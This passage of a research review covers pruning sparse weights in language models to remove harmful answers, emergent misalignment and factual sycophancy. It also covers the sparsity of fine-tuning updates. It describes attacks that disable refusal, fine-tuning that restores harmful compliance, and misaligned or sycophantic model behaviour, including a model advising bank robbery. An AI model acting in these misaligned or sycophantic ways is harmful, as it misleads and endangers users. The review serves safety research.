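The first control deletes randomly chosen weights. Scoring each weight by multiplying it by its gradient favors large weights, and deleting large weights tends to do more damage. Orgad and colleagues therefore matched the random sets to the selected set in both the number of weights deleted from each part of the network and the distribution of their absolute sizes. In three random draws, this magnitude-matched pruning left both harmfulness and utility at about their original levels, so the number and size of the deleted weights can't explain the result.

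Random selection is an easy control to beat, though, because very few individual weights in a large model matter for anything, so any method that finds influential weights would do better. The more demanding control keeps the top-ranked candidates and deletes the next ones on the list, using the same thresholds. Deleting these weights also reduced harmful answers, but by less. The gap was modest in Llama, where deleting the next-ranked weights also did more damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. It was large in both Qwen models, where deleting the next-ranked weights did less damage to other abilities but prevented far fewer harmful answers.

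The ranking is therefore informative, but it doesn't sharply separate weights that produce harmful answers from weights that don't. Removing a different set of weights also reduces harmfulness, so the selected set can't contain everything the model uses to write harmful answers.

As a third control, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to factual knowledge, computing scores on 1,000 trivia questions and trying a range of thresholds. In all three models, lowering trivia accuracy also lowered the ability to give harmful answers, in roughly the same proportion. Since the method can't isolate every ability, its success with harmful answers reflects something about how the models handle those answers.

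It is less clear how much the comparison between harmful answers and factual recall shows, because factual recall is broader. It contributes to nearly everything a model writes, including harmful instructions, which are less useful when their facts are wrong. Some entanglement between the two would therefore appear however the weights were organized. A narrow kind of harmless request, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would be a closer comparison. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may also be separable. Bair and colleagues had already damaged math selectively by removing five attention heads, so harmful answers are unlikely to be the only separable case.

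### A sparse set spread over many layers

The deleted weights are few, but they are spread across the model's layers. Orgad and colleagues tested this by deleting only the selected weights in a particular run of consecutive layers. The scores below are for the separate collection of requests, with the opening forced and refusal disabled. Lower scores mean the deletion worked better.

| Layers in which selected weights were deleted | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
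|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| First half | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Second half | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best run covering half the layers | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

Llama was the only model in which half of the network accounted for the whole effect. When Orgad and colleagues narrowed the search to a quarter of Llama's layers, the best score was 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. If the weights all served a single step in the computation, a few consecutive layers should have been enough.

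The effects of deleting weights are also far from additive in the 14B Qwen model. Deleting the selected weights in either half of the network left harmfulness at 0.63 or more, about the same as the unpruned model's score on the other collection. Deleting the selected weights in both halves lowered it to 0.13. Each half apparently compensates when the other is pruned, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Weights in both halves nevertheless scored high enough to be selected.

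### Weights shared between types of harm

If the selected weights held knowledge of particular crimes, deleting the weights found with one type of harmful request shouldn't affect answers to another type. To test this, Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one type of request, deleted them, and measured the effect on answers to a second type. The test requests covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, adult content and hate speech. A judge model labeled the requests used for selection, and the researchers then checked by hand that none also belonged to the second type. They ran the test only when at least 50 requests were left, because deleting weights selected with fewer requests often damaged the model's general abilities.

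Deleting the weights selected for one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other types. In all three models, the sets selected for different harms overlapped more with each other than with the set selected for trivia. Malware and hate speech have little subject matter in common, so the overlap probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. The shared weights might support something more general, such as continuing to answer despite detecting that a request is harmful. The reduction across types could also occur because deleting the weights makes the models more likely to refuse harmful requests of every type.

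### Producing harmful text and recognizing it

After deleting the weights that produce harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues checked whether the models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, as content moderation requires. The first three rows of the table come from tests in which they forced the opening of the model's reply.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
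|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusals to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |
| Refusals to classify | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |

Pruning almost eliminated the models' ability to write harmful answers, while their explanations got worse but stayed fairly good. This supports the claim that producing harmful text and understanding it depend on partly different weights. Recognition of harmful requests declined more in Llama, which wrongly flagged nearly a third of harmless requests after pruning.

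In ordinary use, however, the pruned models would be poor moderators. They refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, and the Qwen model also refused most requests to classify content. The models showed these abilities only when the researchers forced the opening of the reply. An operator using them for moderation would need to do the same or find another way to reduce refusals.

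In the 14B Qwen model, Orgad and colleagues could delete weights that supported recognizing harm and leave most other abilities intact. When they tried this in Llama, harm recognition, trivia accuracy and coherence declined together. Llama therefore seems to recognize harm using weights that it also uses for language in general.

Orgad and colleagues also compared the sets of weights selected for each ability. For every pair, less than 3.3% of all the weights in the two sets were in both. The sets are largely distinct, but two random sets, each containing 0.001% of the model's weights, would overlap by only about 0.0005%. An overlap near 3% would be thousands of times higher than chance. Weights selected for one ability may also contribute to another, even if they ranked too low to be selected for it.

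The extra caution also affects harmless requests. Orgad and colleagues wrote innocent questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as how to trade on inside information. Before pruning, Llama gave a long answer to 86% of these questions and refused 2%. Afterwards, it gave a long answer to 12% and refused 70%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14B model began 73% of its replies with an apology, and the 32B model began 46% that way. Both usually went on to answer.

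For a user who wants help with a household budget, Llama's result is a serious failure to follow instructions, and the trivia score does not reflect it.

### Whether alignment training concentrates the mechanism

Orgad and colleagues propose that alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, concentrates the production of harmful answers in a small set of weights. They support this by comparing models before and after this training. With the opening forced and a loss of at most 0.05 in trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but by only 48% in the pretrained version.

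OLMo 3 7B is an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, which allows a more detailed comparison. The later stages are supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model to favor the better of two answers. The table uses the same limit on lost accuracy.

| Checkpoint | Reduction, forced opening | Refusal rate before → after pruning | Reduction, refusal disabled as well |
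|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | 33% → 8% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46% | 45% → 13% | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70% | 50% → 58% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 46% → 96% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 79% → 99% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 87% → 99% | 73% |

Harmful answers become easier to remove with each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, though, most of the gain depends on refusal, because disabling refusal lowers the reduction in harmful answers from 82% to 39%. After DPO, the reduction stays high even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment first teaches the model to refuse, and that longer training then concentrates the production of harmful answers itself in a small set of weights.

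The second step is sensitive to the limit on lost accuracy. Orgad and colleagues also report results for a limit of 10% of each checkpoint's own trivia score, or about 0.044 points. With refusal disabled, the reductions were 29% after supervised fine-tuning, 37% after DPO and 29% after reinforcement learning. Raising the limit to 0.05 more than doubles the reduction after DPO. This can happen because the researchers tried a limited number of threshold settings, and one good setting may fall just outside the stricter limit. At a limit of 0.10 the contrast is clear, with reductions of 39%, 94% and 96% in the same order.

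Pruning may reduce harmfulness partly by strengthening refusal, but this can't easily explain the whole effect. Harmfulness did fall further in models whose refusals rose more, with a correlation of 0.66. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which used a different pruning method, found that refusals on one set of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2% without retraining. It attributes the rise to pruning making unsafe first words less likely. But large reductions in harmfulness remain after researchers use an attack to disable refusal in Llama, the Qwen models and the later OLMo checkpoints. Stronger refusal could explain these reductions only if the pruned models kept some form of refusal that the attack missed. Cautionary phrases in some of the garbled answers suggest that this sometimes happens.

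Refusal also seems to depend on few weights, about 3% in the Llama 2 chat models that Wei and colleagues studied. Freezing those weights, however, did little to preserve refusal when the models were fine-tuned further. By contrast, *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports no linearly distinct safety subspace in the weights or activations of five Llama and Qwen models, though individual weights can matter without forming such a subspace.

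The pretrained Qwen models are a problem for the proposal because pruning reduced their harmfulness by 93 to 94%, even though they had no official alignment training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data already contained examples of aligned behavior, since these models refused 40 to 48% of harmful requests before pruning. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it against the data. Pruning also raised the two models' refusal rates to 79% and 96%, and the researchers didn't test the pretrained models with refusal disabled, so the drop in harmfulness may reflect stronger refusal alone.

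Model size also affects whether harmful answers can be separated from other abilities. Among the Qwen chat models, the two were inseparable at 1.5B parameters, separable with a significant loss of other abilities at 7B, and easiest to separate at 14B and 32B. The 1.5B model is also a chat model, so alignment training alone can't be enough to make harmful answers separable.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers obtained the answers for scoring. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so Orgad and colleagues started each of these models' answers with ten tokens from an aligned model's answer. The ordinary instructions also suit a chat model better than a pretrained one. Gradients may therefore have given a clearer signal in the aligned models even if their weights were organized the same way. This could explain part of the gap between the two Llama versions, but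 it less easily explains the gap between supervised fine-tuning and DPO in OLMo, because both of those checkpoints follow instructions.

Evidence from Mistral 7B supports the proposal that safety training makes harmful answers separable. Its chat version learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Pruning reduced its harmfulness by 66% when the opening of its answer was forced, but by only 12% when refusal was also disabled, so learning to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough to make harmful answers separable. But Mistral differs from the other models in many ways, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that finding the cause would require a controlled experiment. One could train two copies of the same checkpoint with DPO, leaving the safety examples out of one copy, and then compare how separable the harmful answers are.

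Even if that experiment confirmed the role of safety training, "concentrates" might be the wrong word for what the training does. Training may have left the knowledge used in harmful answers where it was and made those answers depend on something new, such as a signal that causes later layers to continue the answer. Deleting the weights that carry this signal would then stop harmful answers of every type without removing the knowledge.

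### What fine-tuning brings back

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with answers, from a different dataset than the requests used for pruning and testing. The models regained much of their ability to produce harmful answers. In several of the printed examples, the pruned and unpruned models had similar StrongREJECT scores after this training.

Those scores may overstate the recovery. After fine-tuning, an unpruned model and a pruned model were both asked for a tool that writes fake reviews. The unpruned model described the tool's features in detail, and StrongREJECT scored its answer 0.95. The pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, but its answer still scored 0.81. Orgad and colleagues therefore had a second model rate how useful each answer would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9. The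 pruned models had more answers rated between 1 and 4, some of which looked like harmful answers but contained nothing a user could act on.

As with sycophancy, if the model quickly starts complying with harmful requests again, that is weak evidence that the behavior survived the deletion. But any correct technical details it gives on subjects the 30 examples didn't cover must have stayed in the weights. Orgad and colleagues expected the knowledge to survive because they aimed only to stop the model from producing harmful answers.

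The remaining deficit is harder to interpret. Pruning may have destroyed something that the model would have to learn again from scratch, or 30 examples may have been too few to restore access to knowledge that was still there. Fine-tuning pruned and unpruned models on 300 and 3,000 examples would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap closed quickly, the deleted weights had mostly provided access to the knowledge. The answer affects whether pruning could protect a public model, because someone who can download a model's weights can also collect more than 30 examples.

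## The same pruning test on emergent misalignment and sycophancy

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave broadly, the effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

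Emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusal. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version misbehaved only in a few narrow ways before the bad training, but afterwards it was about as misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training. A pruning experiment therefore has to treat emergent misalignment and compliance with harmful requests as separate targets.

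### Deleting weights before the bad training

Orgad and colleagues used three sets of 6,000 examples, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each set, they followed five steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the chat model on 5,000 of the examples.
2. Have this copy answer the other 1,000 prompts.
3. Score the weights on those answers, with the same signed score as for harmful answers.
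4. Delete the selected weights from the original model, which has never seen the bad advice.
5. Fine-tune the pruned model on the 5,000 examples and compare it with the copy from step 1.

A judge model then scored answers to open-ended questions. An answer counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and had nothing to do with the training subject. These rules exclude garbled text, as well as bad medical advice from a model trained to give it.

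Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment for every combination of the three models and three subjects. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 14B told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider stealing from him. The pruned version suggested couples therapy.

The pruned models still learned the narrow behavior. Orgad and colleagues measured it on the same 1,000 prompts they had used to select the weights, where pruning was most likely to interfere. On a scale from 0 to 10, models without the bad training scored at most 0.54. Fine-tuned models scored high, and pruning made very little difference to their scores. A failure to learn from the training data therefore can't explain the result.

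Deleting random weights of matching size and location had no such effect. Deleting the weights selected for harmful answers sometimes reduced emergent misalignment, but by much less. In most cases, deleting weights selected with one subject also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another, so the sets probably don't consist of weights that store medical or financial knowledge.

The side effects of pruning varied. Deleting the weights selected with the extreme-sports data significantly damaged coding in Qwen2.5 14B. Orgad and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds that gave the least emergent misalignment after training on the same subject. This may make the same-subject results look better than they are, so the transfer between subjects is better evidence.

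This experiment shows that learning the broad behavior depends on a small set of weights already in place before the bad training starts. It can't show where misalignment is stored, because the original model isn't misaligned. It also doesn't show which weights the training changes, so it isn't evidence of a sparse update.

The effect also mostly survived training on 5,000 examples that normally cause emergent misalignment, whereas 30 examples were enough to bring back many harmful answers in the earlier experiment. But the 5,000 examples contain only narrow bad advice, which a model can learn without becoming malicious in general. Training the pruned model directly on malicious answers to many kinds of question would be a harder test.

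### One direction, many weights

Other researchers have found that emergent misalignment depends on very few directions. Turner and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarize, induced it with adapters as small as a rank-one change to a single weight matrix. Such a change usually alters every weight in the matrix. In an MLP matrix of Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 58.7 million weights, more than 700 times as many as the pruning experiments delete.

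Wang and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned collection of 2.1 million. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added each one to the original model's activations. Ten stood out for the misalignment they caused.

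The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes bad advice more likely, and the model then also shows more of that character's other behavior.

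Similar features exist in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models with single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature with the opposite effect, an "assistant persona" feature that weakens in misaligned models. Strengthening it again brought their misalignment score below 1%.

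According to Orgad and colleagues, Fierro and Roger (2026) found that the weight updates that cause emergent misalignment point partly along the same misaligned directions.

A behavior can depend on one direction even if it is spread across many weights. Suppose a persona corresponds to a direction in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, with all 4,096 coordinates equal to 1/64 or −1/64. Zeroing 41 of these coordinates would require deleting about 24 million weights but weaken the persona by only 1%, because about 590,000 weights across the 32 layers contribute to each coordinate.

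Stopping the model from computing the direction may require deleting far fewer weights. If a single neuron adds the persona to the residual stream and responds mainly to three inputs, deleting the weights for those inputs nearly stops it from adding the persona. Deleting the weights through which later layers read the persona could also work. A few weights can therefore control a dense direction, so the pruning and steering results are compatible.

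This could also explain why pruning before training works. Let a be the persona's strength and c a weight that carries it to the output, so that the persona adds ca to the logit of a bad answer. The derivative of ca is c with respect to a and a with respect to c, so small gradient steps raise ca at a rate proportional to a² + c². If a is 0.1 and c is 1, this sum is 1.01. Setting c to zero before training lowers the sum to 0.01, so ca would grow about a hundred times more slowly and training would fit the bad advice by some other route. A real network has many such routes, and this is only a hypothesis about what the deleted weights do.

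The hypothesis fits evidence that the persona exists before the bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and compares them with matched random directions. It also cites work that describes broad misalignment as a solution that training reaches easily.

The fit isn't perfect, partly because "one direction" is a simplification. Wang and colleagues found that different bad datasets activate different combinations of the ten features and lead to different kinds of misbehavior. They also studied GPT-4o, while the pruning experiments used Llama and Qwen models. Measuring persona features in a pruned model after the bad training could connect the two sets of findings. If the features stay weak, the deleted weights help training strengthen the persona, but if they grow while the answers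 stay harmless, the deleted weights carry the persona's influence to the output.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%, though further training on health advice left the model more likely to write insecure code than further training on secure code did. The habit of writing insecure code therefore seems partly separable from the broader misalignment, as in the pruning experiment. The model's quick recovery also suggests that the bad training had left its aligned behavior largely in place.

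### Removing sycophancy with 1,000 weights

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) applied the same kind of pruning to factual sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it or prefers a wrong one. They deleted 1,000 weights each from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, fewer than one row of a weight matrix contains.

They selected the weights with 512 multiple-choice examples in which the model had given in to the user. To protect other abilities, they scored the weights on 256 ordinary instructions and 256 neutral factual questions. The table shows how often the models gave in on new questions, before and after pruning.

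| What the user does | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests or doubts an answer, in the wording used for selection | 57.4% → 37.5% | 51.3% → 29.4% |
| Says which answer they want | 57.7% → 38.7% | 73.6% → 36.0% |
| Pushes back after the model answers | 84.7% → 48.6% | 38.1% → 14.8% |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% → 55.4% | 72.1% → 45.5% |

Deleting random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed these rates by at most half a point. The effect of deleting the selected weights also held on a dataset not used to choose them. But the pruned models were still often sycophantic, so the 1,000 weights are far from the whole cause.

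A system prompt that told the model to reflect did better than pruning on some of these tests, lowering Llama's rate in the first row to 21.8%. It had little effect when the user gave an argument (79.2%). It also cut trivia accuracy from 62.4% to 37.2%, while pruning left accuracy at 61.6%. Most other benchmark scores changed by less than four points after pruning.

Shapira and colleagues then tested in-context updating, their term for changing an answer when a reliable source, such as a textbook or an expert, contradicts it. Standard benchmarks don't measure this ability. The next table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported. The last row instead shows how far a doubt moved the log-odds against the doubted answer.

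| Claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source corrects the model | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| User doubts a correct answer | 3.33 → 2.97 | 14.05 → 8.53 |

A shift of 5.59 raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 73%, while a shift of 3.63 raises it only to 28%. In Llama, pruning weakened the effect of correct information from reliable sources by 53% and the effect of wrong assertions from users by 35%, so the side effect was proportionally larger than the intended one. In Qwen, the figures were 25% and 42%.

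Shapira and colleagues also selected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. The sycophancy set contained 38.8% of these weights in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of about 85% and 70%, and a selection based on trivia questions gave overlaps of about 1%.

They conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure within in-context updating, in which the model gives the user's claim more weight than the evidence justifies. Tests of four commercial models support this. The models followed false claims from apparently credible sources more often than false claims from users, and they followed users about as often when only a private grader would see the answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. A model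 can therefore look less sycophantic simply because it rarely changes its answer.

Some of the overlap could come from weights with a narrower function than updating, which help the model adopt an option named in the prompt. Both selections used multiple-choice questions with an added claim, whereas the trivia control used open questions without one. The Llama results fit this explanation, since pruning reduced the effect of doubts, which name no alternative, by only 11%. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of doubts by 39%, almost as much as that of assertions, so copying an option can't fully explain the overlap there. Testing the pruned models on open questions would help settle this.

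The word "sycophancy" may also cover several mechanisms. The deletion did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their moral views.

### Retraining 3% of the neurons

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a larger set of weights instead of deleting them. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others using sparse autoencoder features. They then translated the probe's weights back into the coordinates of the MLP input, selected the roughly 3% of coordinates with the highest weights, and fine-tuned only the model weights attached to those coordinates.

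Their "neurons" are therefore coordinates of the vector that enters the MLP, not the MLP's hidden units. The 3% figure depends on the coordinate system, as a count of individual weights does. It also covers many more weights than a reader might expect. If it refers to the eleven layers they trained in the larger model, they retrained about 47 million weights.

The results were mixed. O'Brien and colleagues used three sets of questions to measure how often a model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

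| Questions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% → 50.0% | 98.6% → 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% → 50.2% | 98.7% → 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 86.1% |

Sycophancy increased on the political questions in both models, although O'Brien and colleagues say the method matches or exceeds the state of the art on all three sets. The smaller model's scores near 50% are also hard to interpret, because choosing at random between two answers would give the same result.

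O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with a probe trained on raw activations. Its weights were very different, but fine-tuning the coordinates it selected produced a similar pattern, with 79.9%, 69.6% and 92.2% on the three sets in the larger model. The choice of coordinates may therefore matter less than the training examples, though they did not compare their selection with randomly chosen coordinates. A probe also finds activity that predicts sycophancy, and that activity does not necessarily cause it.

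| | Shapira and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Individual weights | Coordinates of the MLP input |
| Amount changed | 1,000 weights | About 3% of coordinates in selected layers |
| Intervention | Deletion | Fine-tuning on non-sycophantic answers |
| Control for location | Matched random weights | A second probe, but no random selection |
| Side effects | Weaker updating from reliable sources; most benchmarks nearly unchanged | More sycophancy on political questions; no general benchmarks |
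| Type of evidence | Partial sparse dependence | A restricted update can change the behavior |

### When a disposition shares weights with a useful ability

If sycophancy and useful updating share weights, deleting those weights makes the model respond less to every claim in the prompt. But a model that is too easily swayed by unsupported claims needs to distinguish them better from supported ones. Before pruning, a wrong claim from a reliable source moved Llama 1.16 times as far as the same kind of claim from a user. Pruning made Llama harder to sway, but it also lowered this ratio to 1.07, so the model distinguished slightly less between the two sources. In Qwen, the ratio rose from 1.53 to 1.69.

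The usual check for side effects would have missed this loss. The pruned Llama scored within about a point of the original on trivia and exams, and could still infer the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. The loss appeared only when Shapira and colleagues tested the ability most similar to the one they wanted to remove. A user who corrects a model's mistake would notice it too, because correct assertions from users had half as much effect on Llama after pruning.

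The overlap is only partial, so a better edit may be possible. Shapira and colleagues left examples of reliable sources out of the data used to choose which weights to protect, to see whether updating would suffer. To make a model less sycophantic, one could add those examples and repeat the selection. If sycophancy still fell while updating survived, the two would be separable. If protecting updating also protected sycophancy, it would be better to train the model on contrasting pairs, in which it should accept a claim with good evidence and reject the same kind of claim without it.

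## Sparse changes made by fine-tuning and how rounding produces them

A comparison of a model's weights before and after training may show that only a small share changed. Whether we can conclude that the new behavior is located in those weights depends on why the other weights seem not to have changed.

### Grafting fine-tuned weights onto the original model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how many of the changed weights a model needs in order to perform a newly learned task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 13 tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favorable. They then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights into the original model. If θ_pre holds the original weights and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones, the grafted model is

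θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_pre

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask γ has a 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each weight that keeps its original value.

Panigrahi and colleagues chose the mask by starting with the 0.001% of weights that had moved the most, then using gradient descent to add or drop weights until the grafted model did the task well. Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task with the larger training sets. Grafting the same number of weights chosen only by how far they had moved worked much worse, so a large change does not reliably indicate that a weight matters.

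The graft works only because the rest of the original model is still there. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, the model failed even when they kept 90% of its weights. The 8,500 weights therefore contain what fine-tuning added, and the ability to read a film review comes from the rest of the network.

Whether fine-tuning leaves a skill in a few weights also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a version of Adam that most language model developers use, no sparse graft performed well. Sparse grafts became possible again when Panigrahi and colleagues penalized the sum of the absolute changes during training, much as the lasso penalizes effects.

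Researchers still use grafting, sometimes on sets much larger than 0.01% of the weights. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copied a span of layers from models trained to reason into matching chat models, with no further training. In all 18 comparisons, this gave higher accuracy than copying an equally wide span from elsewhere. Other researchers counted how many weights training had changed instead of searching for a mask.

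### Most stored weights stay the same after reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms that they class as reinforcement learning, including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps.

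Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. Unlike LoRA's low-rank updates, these updates were close to full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum.

Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the original model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. After DPO, their average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was 41.9%, versus 40.3% with full training. After PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm, their average accuracy on math problems was 72.2%, versus 69.8%.

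In the restricted models, 94.0% of the weights also matched those of the fully trained models after DPO, and 90.5% matched after PRIME. Much of this agreement is automatic, because a weight that didn't change in the first run and was frozen in the second has the same value in both. If about 80% of the weights were frozen in the PRIME experiment, only about half of the others ended up matching. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that tolerance is large when a single training step may move a weight by 0.000003.

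Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

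### Changes too small to show up in 16 bits

Mukherjee and colleagues describe most of the weights as untouched throughout training. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found instead that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at every step. The optimizer computes an update for nearly all of them, but most of the updates are too small for the number format to record.

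Models usually store and use their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. A change generally has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight to alter its stored value.

The Adam optimizer determines the size of a typical change by dividing a running average of recent gradients by a running measure of their size. If the gradient is the same at every step, the ratio is 1 and the weight moves by exactly the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning.

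A weight of 0.02 has a threshold of 0.02/256, or about 0.000078, so it needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The exact number depends on where the weight starts. Stored values near 0.02 are about 0.000122 apart, so a weight that starts exactly on one of them has to move half that distance, which takes about 20 steps. If the steps went up and down at random, the weight would typically need about 400 steps to move that far, because the typical distance covered by a random walk is proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

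Standard training keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where these small steps add up. The model computes its answers with the 16-bit copy, in which a weight changes only when its 32-bit value crosses a rounding boundary. If the trainer kept only the 16-bit copy, a weight of 0.02 would never change at this learning rate.

Most weights are large enough for rounding to cancel a typical step. In five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median absolute weight was between 0.010 and 0.018, and about 95 to 98% of weights were above 0.00077, the size at which a typical step reaches the threshold. In training runs of 400 steps, about 99% of the 16-bit weights, on average, did not change from one step to the next. *AuroraRL* (2026) similarly reports that fewer than 1% of weights changed per step over most of an 800-step run in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

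These figures describe single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared the start and end of a run. More weights cross a rounding boundary as training continues, so the two measurements are compatible. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that the 32-bit update can be nearly dense while the difference between the 16-bit copies is about 99% sparse.

If rounding causes the sparsity, a precise enough format should remove it, and it does. Miahi and Belilovsky credit *RL's Razor* (2025) with finding that training entirely in 32 bits eliminates the sparsity. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same result and reports that the extra precision didn't improve performance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also raised the learning rate while keeping the 16-bit format, and the sparsity largely disappeared in that case too.

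At ten times the learning rate, a weight of 0.02 would need only two or three steps in the same direction to change visibly. Supervised fine-tuning generally uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Miahi and Belilovsky found that their reinforcement learning runs became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. This limit keeps such training at rates where rounding hides most steps.

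Rounding may also help explain why such sparse updates have nearly full rank, because it can make the visible update higher in rank than the real one. Suppose training adds the same small amount to all four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, which is a rank-one change. If rounding hides the change in the two off-diagonal entries, the visible change is diagonal and has rank two.

High rank is weak evidence in any case, because it depends on how small a component is counted. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured the rank of a supervised update to SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. The update had 95% of the maximum rank when counting components at least 1% as strong as the largest, but only 46% when the cutoff was 10%. Random noise had more than 96% of the maximum rank at both cutoffs.

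### Why the training data matter

Rounding alone doesn't explain why familiar training data should produce sparser updates than unfamiliar data. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, look for the answer in how sensitive a model's own answers are to each weight. They measure this with the diagonal Fisher information,

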